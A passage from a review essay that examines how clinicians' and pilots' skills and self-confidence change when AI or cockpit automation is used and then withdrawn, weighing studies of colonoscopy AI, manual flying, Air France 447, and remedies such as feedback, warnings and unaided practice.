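| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted figures suggest that these doctors kept more than half of their gain, but they are misleading because three of the seven, all with relatively low detection rates, performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last stage.

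The experienced doctors are more like the doctors in Poland, but their detection barely changed. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) makes a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, though it still allows a drop of about 5 percentage points. These doctors had also done no better with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and been less affected when it was withdrawn.

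Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. Doctors may become less watchful while they regularly use an AI and recover after it is permanently withdrawn. If so, the drop in the Polish study was a temporary change in attention rather than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian study had no group of doctors who never used the AI. The inexperienced doctors reached the last stage an average of about 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some deskilling.

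*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years, during which half of the examination rooms had AI. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to the same number of similar ones without it. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI arrived improved without it, while the others stayed about the same. The study included 53 doctors and was not randomised, as the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes.

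An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. It contrasts the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced. It also mentions that some of the Japanese researchers had helped develop the AI.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, as well as more of the larger adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems unlikely that this would make doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the patients in the rooms without AI may have been sicker despite the matching. If so, the comparison is less reliable evidence of what happened to the doctors'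 skills.

In a Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in their independent work than doctors who had trained without it. This suggests a lasting benefit, but the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

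Budzyń and colleagues also pointed out that in many of the trials that had shown AI to be helpful, the same doctors worked with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI made them worse at working without it, those trials would have exaggerated its benefit. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided this problem by assigning whole facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration to receive the AI or go without it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't.

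The control facilities had not received the devices, so deskilling among their doctors can't explain the benefit in that study. But the study did not measure how well doctors at the AI facilities would have done without the devices, and Dominitz and colleagues describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined. So far, the drop in the Polish study is a single result that the closest later studies have not reproduced, though none of them is similar enough in design to show that it was wrong.

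### Taking on a model's criteria

Clinicians can change how they make decisions without noticing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed unintentionally after they had seen an AI model's predictions many times. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and started to apply them.

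This would be a real-world counterpart to the experiments in which people learned a wrong rule about tissue samples. However, a case study of one group can't easily separate the model's influence from everything else clinicians read, discuss and experience over the same period. Researchers also have to infer the explanation from changed decisions, because nobody can observe a person absorbing a rule.

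If the explanation is right, switching off the model would not restore the clinicians' earlier judgement. It would be hard to say whether their judgement had become better or worse, since the model's criteria might be better than their own. Their confidence might not change, because someone who has adopted a rule without realising it would mistake its answers for their own opinion and have no particular reason to doubt them.

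### Do clinicians expect to lose their skills?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Among 124 endoscopists in the veterans' study, only a quarter worried about over-reliance, and nearly 78% liked using the AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The endoscopists may have worried less because they were answering about one tool that they knew well.

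These surveys are sometimes the only information about how clinicians see themselves, but they don't measure self-confidence. A surgeon may worry that her profession will lose skills in ten years but still be quite sure of the diagnosis she made this morning. Worrying also doesn't show that someone's skills have declined. The people most at risk may be those who have never worked without an aid and don't know which skills they lack. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that an editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their skills until someone takes it away.

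### What performance implies about confidence

The same change in performance can leave a doctor well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on what her confidence did in the meantime. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time before she gets an aid and is 70% confident on average. With the aid, she is right 80% of the time. The table shows how far her confidence would be from her accuracy after withdrawal, if it had stayed at 70% throughout or had risen to 80% with the aid and remained there:

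| After withdrawal | Accuracy | If confidence stayed at 70% | If confidence rose to 80% and remained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost | 70% | Well calibrated | Overconfident by 10 points |
| Benefit kept | 80% | Underconfident by 10 points | Well calibrated |
| Fall below the starting level | 64% | Overconfident by 6 points | Overconfident by 16 points |

If the benefit disappears, as it mostly did in Leeds, a doctor who came to see the higher accuracy as her own would now trust herself too much. A doctor who never took credit for it would not need to adjust her confidence. If the benefit lasts, rising confidence is justified, and a doctor who still feels as unsure as before may ask for help she doesn't need. The last row is the most worrying because the doctor becomes overconfident even if the aid had no effect on her confidence.

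The table doesn't apply directly to the overtesting trial, which measured how often clinicians ordered a test. A doctor who starts ordering prostate tests again may have become less sure that skipping them is right, or she may never have considered whether it is. The adenoma detection rate doesn't measure accuracy in this sense either, because most patients without a detected adenoma probably don't have one.

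The Polish doctors would also have found it very hard to notice their own decline. In the second period, they performed an average of about 34 colonoscopies each without AI. A typical doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients at the old detection rate, compared with seven or eight at the new one. Chance alone often produces a difference of two or three patients, and a doctor can't learn that she missed an adenoma until another examination finds it or the patient develops cancer. Even a doctor who kept careful count would have had little reason to lower her confidence.

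## What happens to pilots' skill and confidence when cockpit automation is off?

Pilots should find it easier than endoscopists to judge what they can do without automation. A pilot who flies badly by hand can see the altitude and speed drift within seconds, while an endoscopist who misses a growth may never find out. However, many pilots get little practice flying by hand, because the automation does most of the flying and seldom fails.

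Pilots often turn automation off by choice, for example to land by hand on a clear day, but a failure is harder to deal with. When a radiologist's AI stops working, she can still study the scan for longer or ask a colleague. When an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, the pilot has to control the aircraft at once while working out what it is doing and what has failed. The aircraft may also handle differently, because the same fault can disable other systems. The pilot may not have practised for this in months, or may never have done so.

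### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Monitoring does little to prepare people to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but also drew examples from cockpits.

An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that this sense of how much to do and when fades without use. An expert who is out of practice may therefore perform like a beginner when he takes over, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than in normal operation, because people usually take over when something has gone wrong.

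An operator who takes over from automation also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected doesn't have that time.

People who have been monitoring an automated system perform worse when they suddenly have to control it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may have lost track of the system's state, lost skill through lack of practice, or both. A pilot who has only lost track may be flying well again five minutes later, but lost skill does not return that quickly.

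Bainbridge also connected practice with confidence. She knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were there, and she wrote that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Her paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and good tests of that argument took decades to appear in aviation.

### Flying by hand and keeping track

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. In a simulator, the pilots sometimes used the autopilot and sometimes flew by hand, with or without a flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls.

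The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two said they practised even sometimes with all these aids off. While descending towards the airport without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from their course once in 48 chances and from their altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from their course and strayed from their altitude once, but the differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble with speed when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed an assigned speed 12 times out of 32, compared with twice in the other, but the paper's table and text disagree about which condition was worse.

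The pilots did much worse when they lost the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and follows a planned route. They had to navigate with radio beacons instead. All 16 had learned to do this early in their careers, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
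| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Recognising where to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

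About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Some pilots may also have been less attentive that day, which could explain both the mind wandering and the errors.

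The experiment also has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much their skills had declined. It may also overstate the danger, because the copilot worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes. The experimenters asked the pilots about their thoughts but did not report asking how confident they were.

In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the simulated sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, and secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, and 15 eventually identified it. But 15 also followed the false readings until they set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others between four and 13 times.

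### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings at night over the Atlantic. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected.

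| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly after the pilot flying raises the nose |
| About 10 seconds | The copilots recognise a problem with the speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

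The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61. By then the aircraft was climbing too steeply to keep flying. Flight recorder data show that the aircraft responded normally to the controls and that the pilot's inputs caused the stall.

The recorder data can't show why he kept raising the nose. The BEA suggests that he may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, feared that the aircraft was going too fast, or been carrying out an earlier plan to climb. He may also have followed the flight director, which had not switched off with the autopilot. Its guidance bars disappeared and came back several times, and at times they directed him to raise the nose. If he followed them despite the stall warning, he made a commission error while most of the other automation was off.

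In the crash, the pilot's inputs kept the aircraft rolling from side to side, much as those of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator might. The BEA attributes this to surprise and to a change in how the controls worked after the fault. It also found that neither copilot had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude. People often cite the crash as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, or of pilots who can no longer fly by hand, but missing training is a different explanation from deskilling, which means losing a skill the pilot once had. The BEA does criticise training that made it harder for pilots to acquire or maintain basic skills, but we can't tell from the crash whether these two copilots would have flown better earlier in their careers.

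The BEA's report does not list overconfidence among the causes either. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying said that he had no control of the plane at all, and his colleague told the captain that they had "tried everything". The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, although it could once the fault had disabled its automatic protections. If so, he trusted the aircraft too much, but that is little evidence of how confident he was in himself.

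The BEA considered the crew's initial surprise normal. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Those incidents and the 747 experiment suggest that the fault would have troubled many experienced crews. But 14 of the 16 pilots in that experiment lowered the nose when the stick shaker first went off, as the Air France crew needed to do.

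### Does recent practice matter?

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports a test in which 66 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 by hand with uneven engine thrust. They approached a runway, broke off the landing and climbed away. Their total flying hours did not predict how well they flew. But those who had made more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily (the correlation between practice and variation in speed was −0.44).

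Ebbatson concludes that recent practice matters more than how much a pilot has flown by hand over a career. Judging by the p values, however, the comparison favors recent practice, because the thesis used a one-sided test for it, which is easier to pass, and a two-sided test for career experience. The thesis reported links between recent practice and 12 of the 74 performance measures, but a two-sided test would reduce that to five, compared with six for career experience. Chance alone would produce about four links among 74 measures. The link between recent practice and steady speed is the most convincing because it is the strongest for recent practice and because speed matters directly to safety.

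*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hörmann, provides better evidence. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of performance than total flying hours or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* also reports a link between recent practice and fine control, especially among long-haul pilots.

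Pilots in both groups in *Flying the Needles* use autopilots, so the difference between the groups is better evidence about how often pilots need to practise than for the subtitle's claim that automation erodes flying skills. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random.

These results are compatible with the 747 pilots' mostly sound hand-flying. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots in speed or 300 feet in altitude, while the other experiments measured smaller deviations. Pilots can lose some of the fine timing that Bainbridge described and still stay within Casner's limits.

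Today's pilots may have less experience of flying without automation than the 747 pilots, who had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation of operators would never acquire.

Newer evidence is less detailed. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively, moving it back and forth, after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. This is worrying, but the article gives no figure from earlier years, so it doesn't show that pilots are getting worse. It also says that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear their airline's data monitoring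 will flag their mistakes. The European regulator, EASA, wants airlines to balance automation with manual practice, which is difficult if pilots think practising will get them into trouble.

Confidence can also affect practice. Pilots interviewed by Ebbatson described a "catch 22" in which they risked straying outside the permitted limits if they turned the automation off and losing their skills if they left it on. Pilots who trust the automation more than themselves may leave it on, as Lee and Moray's plant operators did. They then get less practice, and their skills may fade enough to justify their low confidence. This also makes the link between practice and skill harder to interpret, because the best pilots may be the most willing to fly by hand.

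### Do pilots know how well they fly by hand?

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, came closest to comparing pilots' confidence with their performance. He surveyed 30 US airline pilots and had them fly five manoeuvres in a simulator without automation or a briefing. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

All 30 pilots agreed, 16 of them strongly, that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, an instrument approach and a missed approach using only basic instrument readings. Their average grades ranged from just under 2.4 for holding (circling while waiting to land) to 3.2 for takeoffs. Gillen concluded that they had "a false sense of confidence".

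The pilots may well have been overconfident, but the survey doesn't quite establish it. A pilot who got a 3 had flown the manoeuvre with minor errors and promptly corrected them, and Gillen had not asked pilots whether they would fly it to licence standard. The survey also left out holding, the manoeuvre with the lowest grades. To measure calibration, Gillen would have had to ask each pilot how likely he was to earn at least a 4 on each manoeuvre, then compare those estimates with the grades.

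Gillen also found that the survey answers did not correlate with the grades. All 30 pilots agreed with the statement about flying with basic instruments, 16 strongly and 14 somewhat. With so few pilots and only two levels of confidence, Gillen could have missed even a fairly strong link.

About 79% of the same pilots agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had worsened over time. Among Ebbatson's pilots, 77% thought that operating automated aircraft had made them worse at manual flying, while 7% thought they had improved. Pilots can evidently notice a decline in their skills and still feel able to cope, and they may be right.

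Earlier surveys found the same worry, though it was less common. In a 1998 Australian government survey cited by Gillen, 43% of pilots said their manual skills had declined after they started flying advanced aircraft. Ebbatson describes a 1985 survey of pilots who had recently moved to the Boeing 767. More than 80% strongly agreed that the new technology could erode manual skills, but only 63% thought their own had suffered. These pilots may have judged themselves more kindly than their colleagues, or they may have been right, since 87% said they flew by hand as much as possible.

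The surveys used different questions and different pilots, so they don't show that confidence has fallen since 1985. The share of pilots who report a decline also doesn't show how large the decline was. None of these studies measured the same pilots' confidence before, during and after they used an automated aid, so Gillen's pilots might have been just as confident, and just as mistaken, before they ever flew an automated aircraft.

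### What simulator checks can reveal

At the time of Ebbatson's research, pilots in Europe had two checks a year by their airline and an annual licence check, but these covered only a few manual flying tasks. His pilots had all just passed a licence check. In the exercise that followed, examiners judged 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. Passing therefore shows that a pilot meets the minimum standard on the tasks tested, but pilots who pass can still differ widely in skill.

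Pilots also perform better in tests they have prepared for. According to the BEA, pilots in simulator training are more or less familiar with the failures they will face, so they don't experience the shock of a real one. The Air France copilots had practised responding to a stall warning when they expected it, and at low altitude. Testing pilots this way can show whether they know what to do, but not whether they would recognise an unexpected problem. Gillen's unbriefed manoeuvres were a better test of this, though his pilots still knew they were in a simulator and about to be graded.

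Airlines could also use checks to measure pilots' confidence. *The Interconnection between Evaluated and Self-Assessed Performance in Full Flight Simulator Training* (Tuhkala, Heilala and colleagues, 2024) compared instructors' evaluations with pilots' self-assessments, so both can be collected in simulator training. Ratings made after a session are less useful than predictions made before it, because pilots who rate themselves afterward have already seen how they flew.

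One pilot's checks would still contain too few manoeuvres to measure calibration well. Suppose a pilot is 90% sure of completing each of ten manoeuvres to standard, but her true chance is 70%. She would still complete at least nine about 15% of the time, and so look well calibrated. An airline could pool predictions from hundreds of pilots to find out whether they were overconfident as a group. If it repeated this as pilots moved to more automated aircraft or to long-haul routes, it could also see whether their confidence changed in line with their skill.

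## What keeps confidence tied to a person's own accuracy?

Asking pilots to predict their simulator results can reveal overconfidence but may not correct it. An airline or hospital could also tell staff how often they are right, warn them about the aid's mistakes, change what the aid displays, or sometimes have them work without it. Most tests of these remedies ended while the aid was still on, and few measured self-confidence.

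### Feedback on one's own decisions

Feedback gives people evidence of their own accuracy that can outweigh an AI's stated confidence. Suppose a woman treats an AI's stated confidence of 80% as if she had already made ten decisions and got eight right. She then makes 40 decisions, learns the result of each, and gets 26 right. Adding these to the first ten gives 34 right out of 50, or 68%, which is close to her true accuracy of 65%. Without feedback, she would have only the AI's 80% to go by. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's confidence aligned less closely with the AI's when they got feedback.

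*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which learning the right answer after each judgement did not improve calibration. One wrong answer given at 80% confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated person would be wrong one time in five. To discover that 80% is too high, a person has to remember many answers given at that confidence and work out what share were right, which few people do.

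In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 241 participants predicted incomes from profiles without an AI. One group first made 20 extra predictions and learned after each whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy in five bands. Before each confidence rating, a second group had to identify evidence in the profile against their prediction and explain why they might be wrong. A third group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and a control group did none of this.

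Over the next 20 predictions, the feedback group and the group that considered the opposite answer had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the control group. Betting did not significantly change ECE. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs.

All three methods also made predictions more accurate. Someone who is 75% confident and right 65% of the time becomes better calibrated if her accuracy rises to 72%, even if her confidence stays the same. Ma and colleagues found no significant change in how often people were overconfident or underconfident on single predictions. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore have come from better predictions rather than more realistic confidence.

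In another experiment, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not, and then everyone worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who had the feedback were better calibrated in their first answers. They also made fewer final errors than the others when the AI's advice was right, but about as many when it was wrong. When the AI's confidence was misleading, the feedback group did worse than the other group, probably because they more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. Ma and colleagues kept the AI on until the end, so this experiment didn't test whether better calibration lasts after the AI is withdrawn.

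Feedback takes time and requires cases with known answers, which are hard to come by in work such as colonoscopy.

People also need feedback to judge an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback after each trial did not adjust to how good the assistant's advice had been. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. Both results concern trust in the aid, and someone can know how often an AI is right without knowing how often they would be right on their own. Feedback about how people use an AI may not teach them this, since in *Designing Against Deskilling* it did not significantly improve people's predictions of their unaided scores.

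### Warnings about the aid's mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with their tissue-sample task, in which a fictitious AI always mislabels one type of picture. People classified 60 pictures with the AI and then 25 without it. The table shows how often they got the mislabelled type wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

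| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
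| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, warned people made significantly fewer errors over the two phases together, and the benefit did not change significantly when the AI was turned off. The third experiment is harder to interpret. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group (24% errors) still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI (6%), while the warned group (15%) did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the warned group's error rate did not differ significantly from the unwarned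 group's either.

The experiments are more convincing together. After the AI was off, people who had read about its errors did better than people who hadn't by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. Roughly pooling the results, using the "20% wrong" group from the first experiment, gives a reduction in mistakes of about 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A sentence or two about an AI's errors at the start of a task can probably reduce the mistakes people carry over from it, at least for the next few minutes.

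It is less clear whether warnings affect self-confidence. Vicente and Matute asked participants how much they trusted the AI, but reported no ratings of how sure participants were of their own answers. Warned participants may have doubted the AI more without learning anything about their own accuracy.

In these experiments, warned people did about as well as the others on pictures that the AI labelled correctly. But the right answer was obvious for most of those pictures. In a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject good advice they can't check. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Staff may also start to dismiss a warning without reading it if it appears every day.

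According to Vicente and Matute, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also help these people remain aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Vicente and Matute object that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

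Knowing roughly how often an AI errs may also not be enough to stop people from following its bad advice. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about errors estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more than anyone else.

Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use. It doesn't require a hospital to check how well doctors perform after the system is withdrawn, or whether their confidence still matches their performance. A hospital could comply fully and still have doctors who repeat the AI's mistakes after the system is switched off.

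### Displays that show reasons or confidence

Aids can also show people when to doubt them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. On half of the missions, a more transparent display showed how the software had scored each vehicle. About half of the students also saw the software's confidence rating, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant 90% and 60%.

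| Condition | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% |
| Transparent display | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% |
| Label "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Label "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The transparent display raised overall accuracy from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because students accepted more of the right advice. They were hardly any better at catching wrong advice. With the basic display, they did no better than the 83% they averaged in 20 practice missions without the software, although they were still learning the task during practice.

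Students agreed more with advice labelled "highly confident" and less with advice labelled "somewhat confident", but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the labels made no overall difference. The labels also carried a risk, since students rejected only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident".

Graded alarms work on a similar principle but have had better results in some experiments. Besides "ok" and "too high", such an alarm might have a level for "potentially too high". Suppose 20 of every 100 alarms on a ward are true. If they all sound the same, a nurse knows only that each has a 20% chance of being true. A graded alarm might mark 20 of them as urgent, of which 15 are true, and the other 80 as possible, of which 5 are true. The nurse can then run to the first group, where the chance is 75%, and check the second when she is free. The drawback is that five patients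 in real trouble get a slower response. Removing alarms judged needless would cut interruptions further, but staff would get no signal for any true event among them.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded alarms helped because people in those experiments had a second task at the same time, so it was useful to know which alarms deserved an interruption. Their own students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each mission. Other experiments asked people to judge the main colour of dot patterns and found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty.

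Whether people should reject low-confidence advice also depends on how often that advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence followed its bad advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all its low-confidence advice, which was sensible because that advice was right only 25% of the time. Rejecting all the vehicle software's "somewhat confident" advice would have been a mistake, because it was right 60% of the time.

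These comparisons all concern how well people use an aid while it is on. The students in the vehicle experiment never worked without the software afterwards, and the researchers didn't ask them how confident they were in their own choices.

### An AI that seems less sure

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment that did test people after the AI was withdrawn. The 300 participants looked at white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements and saw the right answer after each, then made 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after giving their own. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no feedback.

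The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the groups differed only in how its predictions were presented. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw the same predictions with more extreme probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Everyone was far too certain at first, despite the feedback. According to the paper's fitted curve, when people in the first group said there was a 90% chance of a blast, they were right about two-thirds of the time before working with the cautious AI and about three-quarters of the time afterward. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 4.6 percentage points. Calibration in the other two groups did not improve.

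This is close to the comparison that the income experiment lacked. All three groups had the same amount of practice and an equally accurate AI, so neither practice nor the AI's accuracy can explain why only one group became less certain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI's displayed confidence can change people's own confidence after the AI is withdrawn. However, it found only a decrease. People who saw the more certain AI did not become more certain, perhaps because almost half of their answers were already at or below 10% or at or above 90%.

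The cautious AI seems to have made people less confident overall rather than teaching them which cells were hard. They did not improve significantly more than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells. The same display would probably harm people who are already underconfident. It could also harm decisions made with the AI, since people may reject correct advice from a system that seems unsure. The paper cites research in which exaggerating an AI's confidence made joint decisions more accurate. Understating confidence also misinforms users, and the paper argues that they should still be able to see the model's true probabilities and know when a display departs from them.

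The whole experiment took most people less than an hour, so it can't show whether the improvement would last until the next day.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before the AI shows its suggestion. This keeps the suggestion from influencing their first opinion of that patient, but it can't undo the influence of the AI's suggestions about earlier patients. Everyone in the income experiment decided first, and their confidence still moved towards the AI's. The people judging blood cells also answered first, as did those who picked up a bias from an AI while judging whether faces looked sad.

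People who decide first often still change their answers. When the AI was an adviser in Li and colleagues' experiment, people's first answers differed from the AI's in about 31% of cases, and they switched to its answer in roughly three-fifths of those. Switching was often wise, because the AI was right more often than they were.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may reduce accuracy only slightly. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a Hungarian magazine article, describes an American study in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 75% with conventional resources. If the three-point difference is real, deciding first kept most of the AI's benefit. It also takes time, so a pilot responding to a stall warning can't do it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit work where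 speed matters.

The best reason to have people decide before seeing an automated aid's answer may be that it leaves a record of their own judgment. If a doctor enters a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the hospital can later compare both with the patient's actual condition. Without those entries, it can score only the decisions she made with the AI, and she gets no feedback on her unaided judgment.

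### Practising without the aid

Regular work without the aid is the most direct way for people to find out what they can do alone. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect, such as the finding that airline pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. A proper test would randomly assign some doctors or pilots to scheduled unaided practice and later compare the groups' unaided performance and confidence.

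Aviation regulators have acted without such a test. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when the workload is low, and EASA takes a similar position in Europe. But flying by hand adds to the crew's workload, so airlines have reason to limit it to easy conditions. A pilot who has practised only in those conditions may be too confident about flying by hand in difficult ones.

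Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." This discomfort is not necessarily bad, since doctors who do worse without the AI ought to be less confident without it.

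Switching off a useful aid so that clinicians can practice without it means worse care for some patients. If the AI accounts for the gain in adenoma detection in the American veterans' study, a clinic that turned it off for 100 colonoscopies would find adenomas in about five fewer patients. The skill maintained by this practice would mainly help other patients.

Radiologists can avoid this drawback by practising on stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known. They also get immediate feedback this way, which they usually don't get from unaided work on new patients. Without feedback, practice might make calibration worse, because people can become more confident through repetition alone. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way, since a recording can be used to test whether a doctor spots a growth but not whether she would have steered the camera to it.

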